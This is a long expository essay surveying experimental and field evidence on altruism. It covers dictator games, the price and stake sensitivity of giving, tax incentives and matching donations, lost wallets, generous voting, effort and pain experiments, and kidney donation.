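In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators decide how to divide $10, then offered them the chance to take $9 and leave. If they left, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, note that the dictators' first decisions had been quite ordinary, with 70% giving something and recipients getting 25% on average. But about a third of the dictators then took the $9.

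Caring only about who gets how much doesn't seem to explain this choice. A selfish dictator would stay and keep $10, and one who cared about the recipient could stay, keep $9 and give him $1. The people who left paid a dollar so that the recipient wouldn't know they had kept the money, or so that they wouldn't have to think about his disappointment. Almost nobody paid to leave in another version, where the recipient wouldn't learn about the game either way and any gift would look like part of his pay for another task.

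Two-thirds of the dictators stayed when leaving would have kept the game secret, but some of them had meant to keep everything anyway, so staying doesn't show that they cared about the recipient. Koch and Normann tested more directly whether the recipient's knowledge affects giving. They compared a standard game, in which even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, with one in which the recipients didn't know that they were part of an experiment or where the money came from. Giving was about the same in both, and Koch and Normann concluded that people who give in such settings do so for reasons of their own. Their result fits with that of Dana and colleagues if people who care about the recipient's opinion stop giving when they can leave without the recipient finding out, while others keep giving.

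### Outside the laboratory

Dictators in all these experiments know that they are in a study. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) tried to avoid this. In Las Vegas, they had an actor give casino chips to people at bus stops, claiming he was leaving town, while a second actor stood nearby. Sometimes the first actor also mentioned that the person could share the chips. None of the 60 people who didn't know it was an experiment gave the second actor any chips, but some of those who knew did.

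The lack of giving here suggests that people don't go around looking for strangers to split windfalls with. Bardsley similarly notes that anyone could post cash to a name from the telephone directory, and hardly anyone does. But nothing suggested that the other man needed the money, and walking up to a stranger at a bus stop with a handful of chips is odd, so the result is weaker evidence of what people do for someone in need, or for a charity that asks them.

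For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door in the suburbs of Chicago. Some households found a flyer on their doorknob beforehand with the time of the visit, so people who enjoy giving could make sure they were home, and people who dislike being asked could go out or ignore the bell. On balance, the flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%.

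So between 58% and 72% of the giving remained when people had an easy way to refuse. Most of the loss was in donations of under $10. DellaVigna and his colleagues estimated from the full set of results that turning down a fundraiser felt about as bad as losing $3.80 if the charity was local, and $1.40 if it was in another state. This discomfort would explain many small donations, because someone who finds refusing as unpleasant as losing $3.80 may well give $3 to avoid it. It explains a donation of $20 or $50 less well.

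Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army bell ringers outside a supermarket before Christmas. The bell ringers stood either at one of the two main entrances, where shoppers could easily avoid them, or at both, which made avoiding them difficult. Some kept quiet, while others said "please give". The request made people give much more, but it also made many more people use the other door. The silent bell ringers still collected money, although they were easy to ignore.

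The shoppers who used the other door may have cared about the poor more than it seems. Someone who felt nothing when asked could have walked past. People who avoid the request presumably expect to feel guilty if they refuse, or to feel sympathy and give more than they had planned. The experiment doesn't show how many shoppers had each motive.

### Pressure or concern

Dana and his colleagues argue that people give largely because they don't want to disappoint others' expectations or look selfish, even to themselves. This explains why dictators pay to leave, decline free information, and stop giving once the available options make keeping the money look respectable. If people give to look decent, they should stop at whatever amount achieves that, and care little whether another dollar would do the recipient much good.

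On the other reading, people give partly out of real concern for others, and pressure makes them give more. In two of the comparisons in the table, about two-thirds of the giving remained when dictators could take money instead. Koch and Normann's dictators gave to people who didn't know that anyone had given them the money, and larger donors in Chicago mostly kept giving when they could have ticked a box to opt out. None of these results is decisive, since a person may give when nobody is watching so that she can think well of herself. But once the recipient, the experimenter and the neighbours can't see what she does, that wish is the only explanation left on the image reading. It is much harder to test for, and it isn't obvious why she would have it if she didn't think that other people's welfare mattered.

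The surviving shares range from nothing in Las Vegas to about 70% in Chicago, but they shouldn't be averaged, because each experiment removes a different kind of pressure and some add new messages about what is normal. A reasonable guess is that about a third of people keep whatever they can in these games, a smaller group gives even with a good excuse not to, and the rest do what seems to be expected of them. Abraham and Krčál's results fit the first part of this guess, since 36% of dictators made the most selfish choice when they could only give and 32% did when they could also take. But nobody in that study faced both versions, so it can't show whether the same people would be selfish each time.

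Even people who keep everything may care about the recipient. The linear giver described earlier keeps every cent at a price of 1, the price in the standard dictator game, so he looks like someone who doesn't care at all. The recipient is usually another student who is no poorer than he is, so he has no particular reason to think the recipient would benefit more from the money. The dictator game is therefore a poor test of whether people care a little about strangers, because a little concern isn't enough to make anyone give at that price.

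## Does generosity fall when it costs more?

People who care too little about strangers to give in the standard dictator game may give when the price of giving is lower. When Andreoni and Miller used their token budgets to vary that price, students gave up a larger share of their money as giving became cheaper.

| Price of giving | Average share given up | Recipient gets, if the dictator could have kept 100 |
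|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% | 148 |
| 0.33 | 32% | 96 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 62 |
| 1 | 23% | 23 |
| 2 | 21% | 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 7 |
| 4 | 9% | 2 |

Only 34 students faced the two extreme prices, so those rows are the least reliable. As the price rose ninefold, from 0.33 to 3, the share given up fell by about a third. The amount recipients received fell far more, mostly because each dollar given up bought them less.

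The students also chose consistently. A student contradicts herself if she picks division A when she could have had division B, but picks B on another budget where she could have had A with money to spare. Of the 176 students, 18 contradicted themselves at least once, but for 14 of them a tiny change in a choice would have removed the contradiction. About 78% of people choosing at random would have contradicted themselves, even with the smaller set of eight budgets. So the students weren't just confused, and a utility function can describe the choices of nearly all of them. It doesn't explain why they made those choices, since someone who gives only to look decent may also choose consistently.

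### One formula for several kinds of giver

Andreoni and Miller used the utility function

U = [a·x^ρ + (1−a)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *x* is what the giver keeps and *y* is what the other person receives. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the giver's own payoff, and at *a* = 1 he is completely selfish. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how willing he is to accept a smaller payoff for one person in return for a larger one for the other. At ρ = 1, he is the linear giver from the start, who looks only at a weighted total. As ρ approaches 0, he becomes the fixed-share giver. When ρ is very negative, he cares almost entirely about whichever of the two has less, so he equalises.

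A woman with *a* = 2/3, ρ = 1/2 and an income of 100 gives until the utility she loses by paying for one more unit equals the utility she gets from the other person having it. At a price *p*, that happens when *y* = *x*/(4*p*²). If the price is 1, the other person gets a quarter of what she keeps, so she keeps 80 and gives 20. If the price is 0.25, he gets four times what she keeps, so she keeps 50 and gives up 50, which provides him with 200.

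Suppose another man has the same *a* but ρ = −1. At a price of 1, he keeps about 59 and gives up 41. At 0.25, he keeps about 74 and gives up only 26, though the other person now receives 104. He gives up less when giving is cheap because a small sacrifice is enough to raise the other person's payoff to where he wants it. So we can't infer how much people care from whether they spend more or less on giving when the price changes.

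Andreoni and Miller assigned each student who didn't exactly match a pure type to the closest one. In total, this put 47% of all students in the selfish group, 30% with the equalisers and 22% with those who maximise the total. They then estimated *a* and ρ for the students in each group who weren't exact matches. These estimates imply the following behaviour.

| Students who are roughly | Share given up at a price of 0.25 | At 1 | At 4 |
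|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 32% | 5% | under 1% |
| Total-maximising | 87% | 28% | 2% |
| Equalising | 30% | 38% | 47% |

About a quarter of the students were roughly selfish. They would give almost nothing in a standard dictator game, where each dollar they give up gets the stranger one dollar, but nearly a third of their money when each dollar gets the stranger four. They care about strangers, but not enough to give much at the standard rate.

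Under the formula, a person facing a given price gives the same share of any income, so it can't describe the satiable giver. We therefore can't infer from a good fit to choices over a few dollars whether people would give a larger share if they had much more.

### What happens when the tax break disappears

Outside the laboratory, tax law changes the price of giving for millions of people at once. Americans who itemise, or list their deductible expenses on their tax returns, can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income. At a tax rate of 24%, giving a dollar costs them 76 cents. Taxpayers who take the flat standard deduction instead get nothing back for giving, so a dollar given costs them a full dollar.

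In 2017, Congress nearly doubled the standard deduction, from $12,700 to $24,000 for a married couple. About a fifth of taxpayers stopped itemising and lost their tax incentive to give. *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving* (Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2024) uses survey data on 4,232 people to compare those likely to stop itemising with those unlikely to. It estimates that each taxpayer who stopped itemising gave about $880 less, and that the reform cut giving by about $20 billion a year. Roughly a fifth of the drop came from people who had given early, before the change took effect.

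Allowing for that, they put the price elasticity at about −0.6 for the average donor. If the price rises by 10%, charities receive about 6% less, but donors spend about 3% more because each dollar the charity gets now costs them more. The reform also left many donors with more money after tax, which probably made the fall in giving smaller. For people who faced the higher price without much extra income, the elasticity was more negative than −2, so they cut both what charities received and their own spending.

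The response also depended on who received the gift. Giving to religious congregations hardly changed, while giving to other organisations, including many that help people in need, fell. Members of a congregation may see their gifts as dues they owe regardless of tax treatment, though the data can't confirm this.

Economists have written more than a hundred papers on tax incentives for giving and are still far from agreeing. Han and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement reflects real differences in how donors respond, since they find very different responses within one country after a single reform. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving*, a review of 52 studies, reports that donations rise by $1.30 for each extra dollar of tax benefit. That would mean donors spend more of their own money when giving gets cheaper. The Roundtable represents donors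 and has an interest in that conclusion, but the figure is well within the range academics have found.

### Why a bigger match may not help

Charities also lower the price of giving by finding a wealthy supporter who promises to match other people's gifts. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested this with an American civil-liberties group that was writing to 50,083 previous donors. A third of the letters offered no match, and the rest offered one, two or three dollars for every dollar given.

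| Offer | Price of giving | Share who gave | Donors' own money per letter | Total per letter, with the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1 | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 0.50 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 for each $1 | 0.33 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 for each $1 | 0.25 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across the three offers, a match raised the amount donors gave per letter by 19%, because more people gave while the average gift stayed about the same. But donors gave no more when the match was three to one than when it was one to one.

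A donor who takes account of the price could still send the same cheque under all three offers. The fixed-share giver would, because he wants to spend a certain amount on others and is happy for it to go further. But he would also send that cheque with no match, so his behaviour doesn't explain why giving jumped when a one-to-one match was offered. That jump probably has little to do with price. Karlan and List suggest that a match may reassure people that the charity is a good one, or that now is an important time to give. The results by state also suggest that something other than price was involved. The match raised giving by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush and had almost no effect in the others, although it cut the price equally in both. Perhaps liberals in conservative states felt more encouraged to learn that somebody else supported the cause.

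A less flattering explanation is that donors give for the warm glow and don't much care how many people they help. In a survey by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, people valued famine relief in Ethiopia about as highly as famine relief in the whole of Africa. Donors like that would also give the same amount however much it helped, so Karlan and List's experiment can't distinguish them from fixed-share givers, who do care how much others receive. Richer matches may also have some effect. Only about 240 people gave in each matching group, and moving from one-to-one to three-to-one could have raised gifts by as much as a quarter without the experiment clearly detecting it.

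*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) combined 137 estimates from 26 papers on experiments that varied the price of giving with a match or a rebate. The average elasticity was −1.75 for the amount charities received, −0.50 for the cheques donors wrote, and close to zero for what donors paid after any refund. Because all three measure the same decisions, it could be accurate to say both that giving is "highly responsive" to price and that people spend about the same on others at any price.

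The near-zero average is consistent with the fixed-share giver, but it combines different responses to the two schemes. Under both a one-to-one match and a 50% rebate, a dollar for the charity costs the donor fifty cents. Yet the amount charities received responded much more strongly to matches, with an elasticity of −2.44, than to rebates, with one of −0.73. This is probably because many people decide what cheque to write and only partly adjust it to the scheme. If a donor writes a $20 cheque either way, the charity gets $40 with the match and he pays $20, while with the rebate the charity gets $20 and he pays $10. A good part of the apparent response to a match may therefore come from donors who barely change the cheques they write.

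Clochard and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak effects are less likely to be published. Correcting for this moves the elasticity of what charities receive from −1.75 to about −1.1, and they expect a new study's estimate to fall between about −4.3 and 0.8. It is fairly certain that charities receive more when giving is cheaper, but how much more varies widely between studies.

### Higher stakes

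Raising the stake in a dictator game doesn't raise the price of giving. If the sum to be divided goes from $10 to $1,000, giving away half costs the dictator a hundred times as much, but the recipient also gets a hundred times as much, so the price of giving the recipient a dollar is still $1. People who dismiss the game because its sums are small often argue that sharing $10 is easy and that people would be much meaner with $10,000, which is an objection about the size of the stake.

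As the stakes rise, only the satiable giver, of the three described at the start, would change the share he gives. He would give a larger share once he has enough for himself. Someone who refuses to lose more than a certain total would give a smaller share. Raising the stakes could therefore, in principle, distinguish these two people, which price experiments can't easily do.

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both players with nothing. Raising the stakes had almost no effect on these offers, perhaps because rejecting an offer then means giving up more money. In the dictator game, people offered a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher, by 0.14 standard deviations, which is so small that the two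 distributions overlap almost completely.

That average comes mostly from small sums. In the typical dictator study, the high stake was only $20. The drop tended to be larger when the gap between the stakes was bigger, and Larney and colleagues' estimates imply a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations when one stake is a hundred times the other.

In Bangladeshi villages, Andreas Leibbrandt and colleagues had people divide either about a day's wages or a hundred times as much. *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (Lehtinen, 2024) reports that dictators, the people deciding the split, gave away 25% of the small sum but only 3.7% of the large one. The average gift still rose from 25 taka to 370, or from a quarter of a day's wages to nearly four days'. This rules out a fixed cap on the amount people give, at least on average, but is consistent with their willingness to give growing more slowly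 than the sum.

In another version of the same experiment, the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it. Dictators then left the recipient 29% of the small sum and 33% of the large one. When the sum was a hundred days' wages, they left the recipient about nine times as much as dictators did when the money started as their own. Each version had only about 45 people, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. People apparently still respect what belongs to someone else at stakes high enough to make them less generous.

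### Lost wallets

A much larger experiment supports this. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, the assistant approached an employee at a bank, theatre, hotel or post office, claimed to have found the wallet round the corner, asked the employee to take care of it and left in a hurry. The researchers then recorded whether anyone contacted the owner.

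Employees reported 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with about $13. In three countries, the researchers also tried about $94, and employees reported 72% of those wallets. Part of that increase reflects the choice of countries. According to The Economist, the larger sum raised the reporting rate by about ten percentage points over the smaller one. Neither the general public nor professional economists had predicted that employees would report wallets more often when they held more money.

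Altruism doesn't explain the result if the employee is deciding whether to steal. An employee who values the owner's dollar at thirty cents gains seventy cents from each dollar he pockets, so the fuller the wallet, the more he should want to keep it. But many employees may never seriously consider stealing, and may instead be choosing between writing to the owner and leaving the wallet in a drawer. For them, helping takes a few minutes whatever the wallet contains, but it does the owner more good if there is $94 inside, so altruism gives them more reason to write when the wallet is fuller.

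Another result suggests that some of them were thinking of the owner. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that people were more likely to get in touch when the wallet contained a key, which is useful only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people acted partly from concern for the owner and partly because they didn't want to see themselves as thieves. The second motive should grow with the sum, since keeping $94 feels more like theft than neglecting an empty wallet. Witnesses and security cameras made no difference, which suggests that fear of getting caught doesn't explain their honesty. Still, these were employees handed a wallet at work, and someone who finds one alone in the street may behave differently.

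### Giving people $10,000

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Ryan Dwyer, William Brady and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. The recipients lived in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. The researchers had asked half of them to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. Both groups were about equally generous, which the researchers had not expected.

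This is good evidence that generosity doesn't disappear once real money is involved, but weaker evidence about generosity to strangers. Spending that benefits others can include a meal with friends or a parent's medical bill, and the giver often enjoys the result too. The charitable donations, about 17% of the money, are closer to what a dictator game measures, and they are somewhat below the average gift in that game. The participants had also just received an extraordinary present from strangers, which may have put them in a giving mood, and people are more generous with a windfall than with money they have earned.

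### Voting for a tax

Some generous choices cost almost nothing. Suppose a ballot measure would tax everyone $100 to help the poor, and a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Her expected cost of voting yes is $100 divided by a million, or a hundredth of a cent. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971) that people who give little of their own money may vote for generous policies because they can feel charitable at almost no cost. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed the idea in *Democracy and Decision* (1993), where they compare voters to fans who cheer to support their team without expecting to change the score.

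A small expected cost isn't enough to explain a generous vote, however, because the expected benefit is small for the same reason. Suppose the measure only moved $100 from this voter to one poor person, and she values each dollar that person receives as much as thirty cents of her own. If her vote decided the outcome, she would lose $100 and gain the equivalent of $30. A one-in-a-million chance of deciding it reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so the price of giving stays the same, as it does with a higher stake, and she should still vote no.

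The result changes if she also gets a benefit that doesn't depend on who wins. If voting yes gives her a warm glow worth one cent, she gets it whatever the outcome, and it is worth a hundred times the expected cost of her vote. She wouldn't donate $100 for the same one-cent glow. In its strict form, then, the low-cost hypothesis is about the satisfaction of acting well, and people with very little concern for the poor could still vote generously.

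But a real tax also differs from a donation, apart from any warm glow, because everyone has to pay it. If this voter's ballot is decisive, her $100 comes with $100 from each of her fellow citizens. For someone who cares mainly about the poor, that is a far larger match than any charity offers. She might refuse to donate $100 on her own and still sincerely support a tax that takes $100 from her and everyone else.

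Laboratory elections can separate these explanations by changing the chance that one vote decides the outcome while keeping the payoffs the same, but their results conflict. Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) found that when their vote was less likely to count, people were more inclined to choose the morally better option over the one that paid them more, as the hypothesis predicts. Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) had participants vote on whether to give money to charity and found little support for the hypothesis. Participants mainly tended to vote yes when they expected others to. Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) found that the chance of being decisive did not affect how far people followed their own financial interests when voting on redistribution. In all these experiments, a vote was far more likely to count than in a national election, so they may have missed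 an effect that appears only when the chance is tiny. The low-cost hypothesis is a plausible account of generous voting, but the direct evidence for it is mixed.

The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer applied a looser version of this idea to the environment, using German survey data. They found that people who worried more about the environment behaved differently mainly where it was easy, such as in recycling and shopping. Their concern had much less influence on whether they drove or how they heated their homes. We would expect this pattern from people whose concern is real but modest, whether they care about the environment itself or about doing their part. The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment, since driving and recycling differ in many ways besides expense and effort.

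Some people won't help others even when helping would also earn them money. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students some choices of this kind. In one, the student held 10 tokens, the other person held 130, and the student decided how much every token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A higher value gave both of them more money. Seven of the 34 chose less than ten cents, giving up some of their own money so that the other person would get less. Students rarely did this when they held more tokens than the other person. The group was small, so the proportion is only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that some people mind being worse off than a stranger more than they value the stranger's gain.

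### Cage-free eggs

The best-known gap between how people vote and what they buy concerns farm animals. In 2008, about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which required farmers to give laying hens enough room to stand up, turn around and spread their wings. At the time, cage-free eggs made up well under a tenth of the American market, although most large supermarkets sold them. Massachusetts voters passed a similar but stricter law in 2016 with about 78% of the vote. Unless cage-free buyers turned out in extraordinary numbers, many people must have voted against the way the eggs they bought every week were produced.

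Economists call this the vote-buy gap. The low-cost hypothesis could explain it, since shoppers pay the higher price every time while voters pay almost nothing in expectation. There are other reasons too. Buying cage-free eggs affects a few hens, while a law affects millions, so a person who cares about hens gets much more for her money from the law. Some voters may have expected farmers to bear the cost. And many people don't think about hens when they buy eggs, but do when they read a ballot question about them. We can't tell from the gap how much each of these contributes, or conclude from it that the voters were insincere.

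A shopper might be willing to pay fifty cents more per dozen eggs for better conditions for the hens, when cage-free eggs cost $1.50 more. She can truthfully tell a pollster that she wants hens out of cages without paying anything. She may well vote for a ban too, either because it would help so many hens or because she likes being on their side. At the shop she still buys the cheaper eggs, but she would switch if the price difference fell to forty cents. Anyone who relied on the poll alone would overestimate how much she would give up for the hens, though it would also be wrong to conclude from her shopping that she doesn't care about them.

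## Will people bear effort, pain or danger for strangers?

Researchers often study giving with money because they can set the exact cost to the giver. But people also give strangers their time and effort, and a few accept pain or the risk of death to help them. If self-interest limits altruism in general, it should limit these kinds of help too.

### Late for a talk

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to the building next door to record a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. An assistant had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that they should go straight over, and others that they were already late. Students counted as helping even if they only told somebody about the man. Five of the eight with time to spare helped,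 as did 10 of the 22 told to go straight over, but only one of the 10 told they were late.

About half the students were on their way to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim after a priest has walked past him. The study is famous for the irony that some of these students stepped over the man in the doorway. Of the 19 students who had read the parable, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the 21 who were going to talk about careers. Darley and Batson concluded that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, but with so few students, the parable may have had no effect or may have raised helping by as much as 50 percentage points. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald criticised the no-effect conclusion in 1975.

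The effect of hurry is better supported, but only ten students were late, so the true share of late students who would help could be as high as 45%. It is less clear that the late students were acting out of self-interest. Stopping would have taken a few minutes, but it would also have delayed an experimenter who was relying on them. Darley and Batson suggested that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why the students didn't stop. Batson tested this with another 40 students in 1978 and found that being late reduced helping mainly when students thought their arrival mattered to the experimenter.

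Other seminarians said that they had seen the man but only realised later that he might have needed help. People can't weigh a delay against a need they haven't noticed, so hurry may have reduced helping without making these students any less willing to give up a few minutes for a stranger.

### Working for someone else's reward

Researchers can control physical effort more easily than hurry. In *Aging Increases Prosocial Motivation for Effort*, Lockwood, Abdurahman and colleagues (2021) let people choose between resting for one credit and squeezing a handgrip for two to ten credits. The squeeze required between 30% and 70% of the person's maximum strength, and the credits went either to the participant or to someone else. When the effort was high, the 95 younger adults less often chose to work for others than for themselves. They also squeezed less hard when they did work for others. The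 92 older adults, aged 55 to 84, were more willing to work for others than the younger adults.

Patricia Lockwood's group first reported this pattern in 2017. In the University of Oxford's *Helping others can be too much effort*, her co-author Matthew Apps called many of us "rather apathetic" about making an effort for other people. The pattern also holds for tasks that don't require physical strength. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants clicked boxes on a screen in a set order within a time limit, and the gap between working for themselves and for others again widened as the task got harder.

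A widening gap might look like evidence that people refuse to give up more than a certain amount for others. But someone who simply gives other people's rewards a fixed weight below 1 would show the same gap. Researchers usually find that the cost of effort rises with its square, so the value of working is

value = *w*·*R* − κ·*E*²,

where *R* is the reward in credits, *E* is the effort level from 1 to 5, κ is how much the person dislikes effort, and *w* is the weight on whoever receives the credits. Suppose a woman has κ = 0.2, with *w* = 1 for herself and *w* = 2/3 for a stranger. At the lowest effort level, working costs her 0.2, so she will work for two credits whoever gets them. At the highest level, working costs her 5. For eight credits of her own she still works, because 8 − 5 = 3 is more than the one credit she gets for resting. For a stranger's eight credits, working is worth 5.3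 − 5 = 0.3 to her, while the stranger's one credit for resting is worth 0.67, so she rests.

A researcher who assumed that the participant valued both people's credits equally would conclude that she minded effort one and a half times as much when it was for someone else. But her choices alone can't show whether she minded the effort more or valued the stranger's credits less. The effort experiments therefore show that people care less about a stranger's small earnings than about their own, as the dictator game does, but they aren't evidence of a ceiling on altruism.

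Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, kept the handgrip but replaced the credits with electric shocks. In each trial, participants could rest and accept six painful shocks, or squeeze to reduce the number to between one and five. The 50 participants chose to squeeze in 71% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 67% when they were for themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also squeezed equally hard for both, even though they rated the stranger's shocks as less unpleasant than their own. The stranger was actually an accomplice who received no shocks. Six participants doubted that he existed, but excluding them didn't change the main result.

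People who seem apathetic about earning money for a stranger may therefore work as hard to spare a stranger pain as to spare themselves. But no one in this study worked for money, and the participants turned down about a third of the chances to spare themselves pain. If they didn't mind the shocks much, treating a stranger's pain as equal to their own would be easier.

### The price of a shock

An earlier experiment found that people care even more about a stranger's pain than about their own. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had people choose between combinations of money and painful shocks. Each of the 80 "deciders" made about 150 choices, such as between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15, according to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*.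 The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to her in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. She decided alone and in secret, and the experimenters carried out one of her choices at the end.

On average, deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger.

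A reluctance to hurt someone for profit explains these choices better than the idea that the deciders valued a stranger's welfare at twice their own. Someone who gave a stranger's payoff twice the weight of her own, and valued every pound equally, would give away all her money in a standard dictator game. When these deciders could donate some of their winnings to charity at the end, they gave 20% on average. Also, if the stranger minded shocks about as much as they did, he would pay only 20p to avoid one, so he would rather have had the 40p they gave up to spare him.

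Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, tested this by also asking people whether they would take a shock so that a stranger got money. The 63 participants accepted or rejected offers that combined up to $2 with a shock of varying strength. Like Crockett's deciders, they rejected more offers when the stranger would get the shock and they would get the money than when they would get both. They rejected the most offers when they would get the shock and the stranger would get the money, but they accepted some of these even though they gained nothing.

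Both results make sense if people have a modest concern for others' welfare and a separate reluctance to cause harm. Suppose a woman minds getting a shock as much as losing 20p, and gives a stranger's welfare a quarter as much weight as her own. Apart from her concern for how he feels, she minds causing his shock as much as losing 35p. If he minds shocks as much as she does, she will accept the following offers.

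| Who gets the shock | Who gets the money | She accepts if the money is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| She does | She does | 20p |
| The stranger | She does | 0.25 × 20p + 35p = 40p |
| She does | The stranger | 20p ÷ 0.25 = 80p |

The third row shows that she doesn't care more about the stranger than about herself, although the second row alone would suggest that she does. I chose the numbers to reproduce Crockett's average, but the explanation also implies that people who are very reluctant to hurt a stranger aren't necessarily willing to suffer for him. In line with this, Volz and colleagues found that how people weighed pain against money in one of these situations didn't predict how they weighed it in the other.

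The reason for the extra 35p is less clear. In some of the offers Volz and colleagues used, the stranger got both the shock and the money. Participants were about as reluctant to accept these as offers in which they kept the money themselves, which suggests that they didn't only dislike profiting from someone's pain. They may just have been careful because they couldn't feel the stranger's pain and so couldn't know how bad it would be.

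### What people imagine they would do

Most people expect to behave well when someone else's pain is at stake. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and had them meet another participant, who would then receive 20 shocks. Before each shock, they could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. They then watched a video of the person's hand, which they thought was live but was a recording of real shocks. The experimenters would multiply any money left by a random number of up to ten, so a participant could go home with as much as £200.

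On average, these participants kept £12.52 of the £20, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and imagined taking part. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. When the researchers asked 88 others to predict the result, 74% thought people would do more to prevent the shocks if the experiment was real.

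People seem to predict their behaviour much better when they go through a situation step by step than when they read a paragraph about it. With only a short description, it is easy to remember that one shouldn't hurt people, but harder to feel how tempting £200 would be. In a further experiment, fifteen people met the other participant, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who had real money, though the groups were small, so the study may have missed a difference.

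FeldmanHall and colleagues stress how little the rule against harming others influenced their participants. But the participants still gave up 37% of their money to protect a stranger, even though each pound could have become ten if kept. That is more than the average of 28% that people give in dictator games.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Experimenters can't ask anyone to accept serious injury, so evidence about larger sacrifices has to come from people who have chosen to make them. In the United States, a few hundred people a year, or roughly one in a million, give a kidney to a stranger.

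The operation is safer than many people assume. Studies of national records by Dorry Segev, Allan Massie and their colleagues found that about three in 10,000 American living donors died within three months of surgery in the 1990s and 2000s, and about one in 10,000 since 2013. These figures include people who gave to relatives. Abimereki Muzaale and colleagues estimated in 2014 that donors had a 0.9% lifetime risk of kidney failure, compared with 0.14% for similarly healthy people who kept both kidneys. Donors also usually need several weeks to recover from what is major surgery.

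This is a lot to give up, but the recipient may gain years of life. Suppose the pain, lost time and later risks are together as bad for the donor as losing three months of life, and the recipient gains eight years. The donor then loses the equivalent of 0.25 ÷ 8, or about 0.03, years of life for each year the recipient gains. Someone who valued a stranger's welfare at 0.3 of her own, like the linear giver described at the start, should donate without much hesitation, even if the true ratio is several times higher.

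Almost nobody donates a kidney to a stranger. This may be because most people value strangers far less than this weight implies, or because they have a limit it doesn't capture, such as a refusal to make any very large sacrifice. Many people are also medically unsuitable, and many more wrongly think donating is very dangerous or have never considered it, which isn't the same as refusing.

Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 20 similar people who hadn't. They reported in 2014 that the donors had a larger right amygdala, a region involved in recognising fear, and that it responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. Earlier studies had found the opposite in people with psychopathic traits. These results are suggestive, but differences in brain structure between groups this small often fail to replicate. The scans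 also took place after the donations, so they can't show whether the differences led anyone to donate.

A larger study, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023), included 347 people who had made rare sacrifices for others, among them kidney donors, bone marrow donors and people who had rescued someone from danger. Compared with ordinary people, they were more honest and humble, and their generosity declined less when the recipient was less close to them. They also reported less personal distress at other people's suffering. If people made these sacrifices mainly to relieve their own discomfort, as Mandeville's account of helping suggests, we would expect them to report more distress. However, these people had also agreed to fill in questionnaires for researchers, so they may be more helpful than others who made the same sacrifices.

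### Risking death

The Carnegie Medal goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save others. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 94 people received it in 2016, 12 of whom died in the attempt. One recipient, ten-year-old Kiera Larsen, saved a two-year-old from a moving car but was herself struck and killed by it. Another, 72-year-old Louis Scharold, reached into a wrecked vehicle beside burning trucks to pull out the driver.

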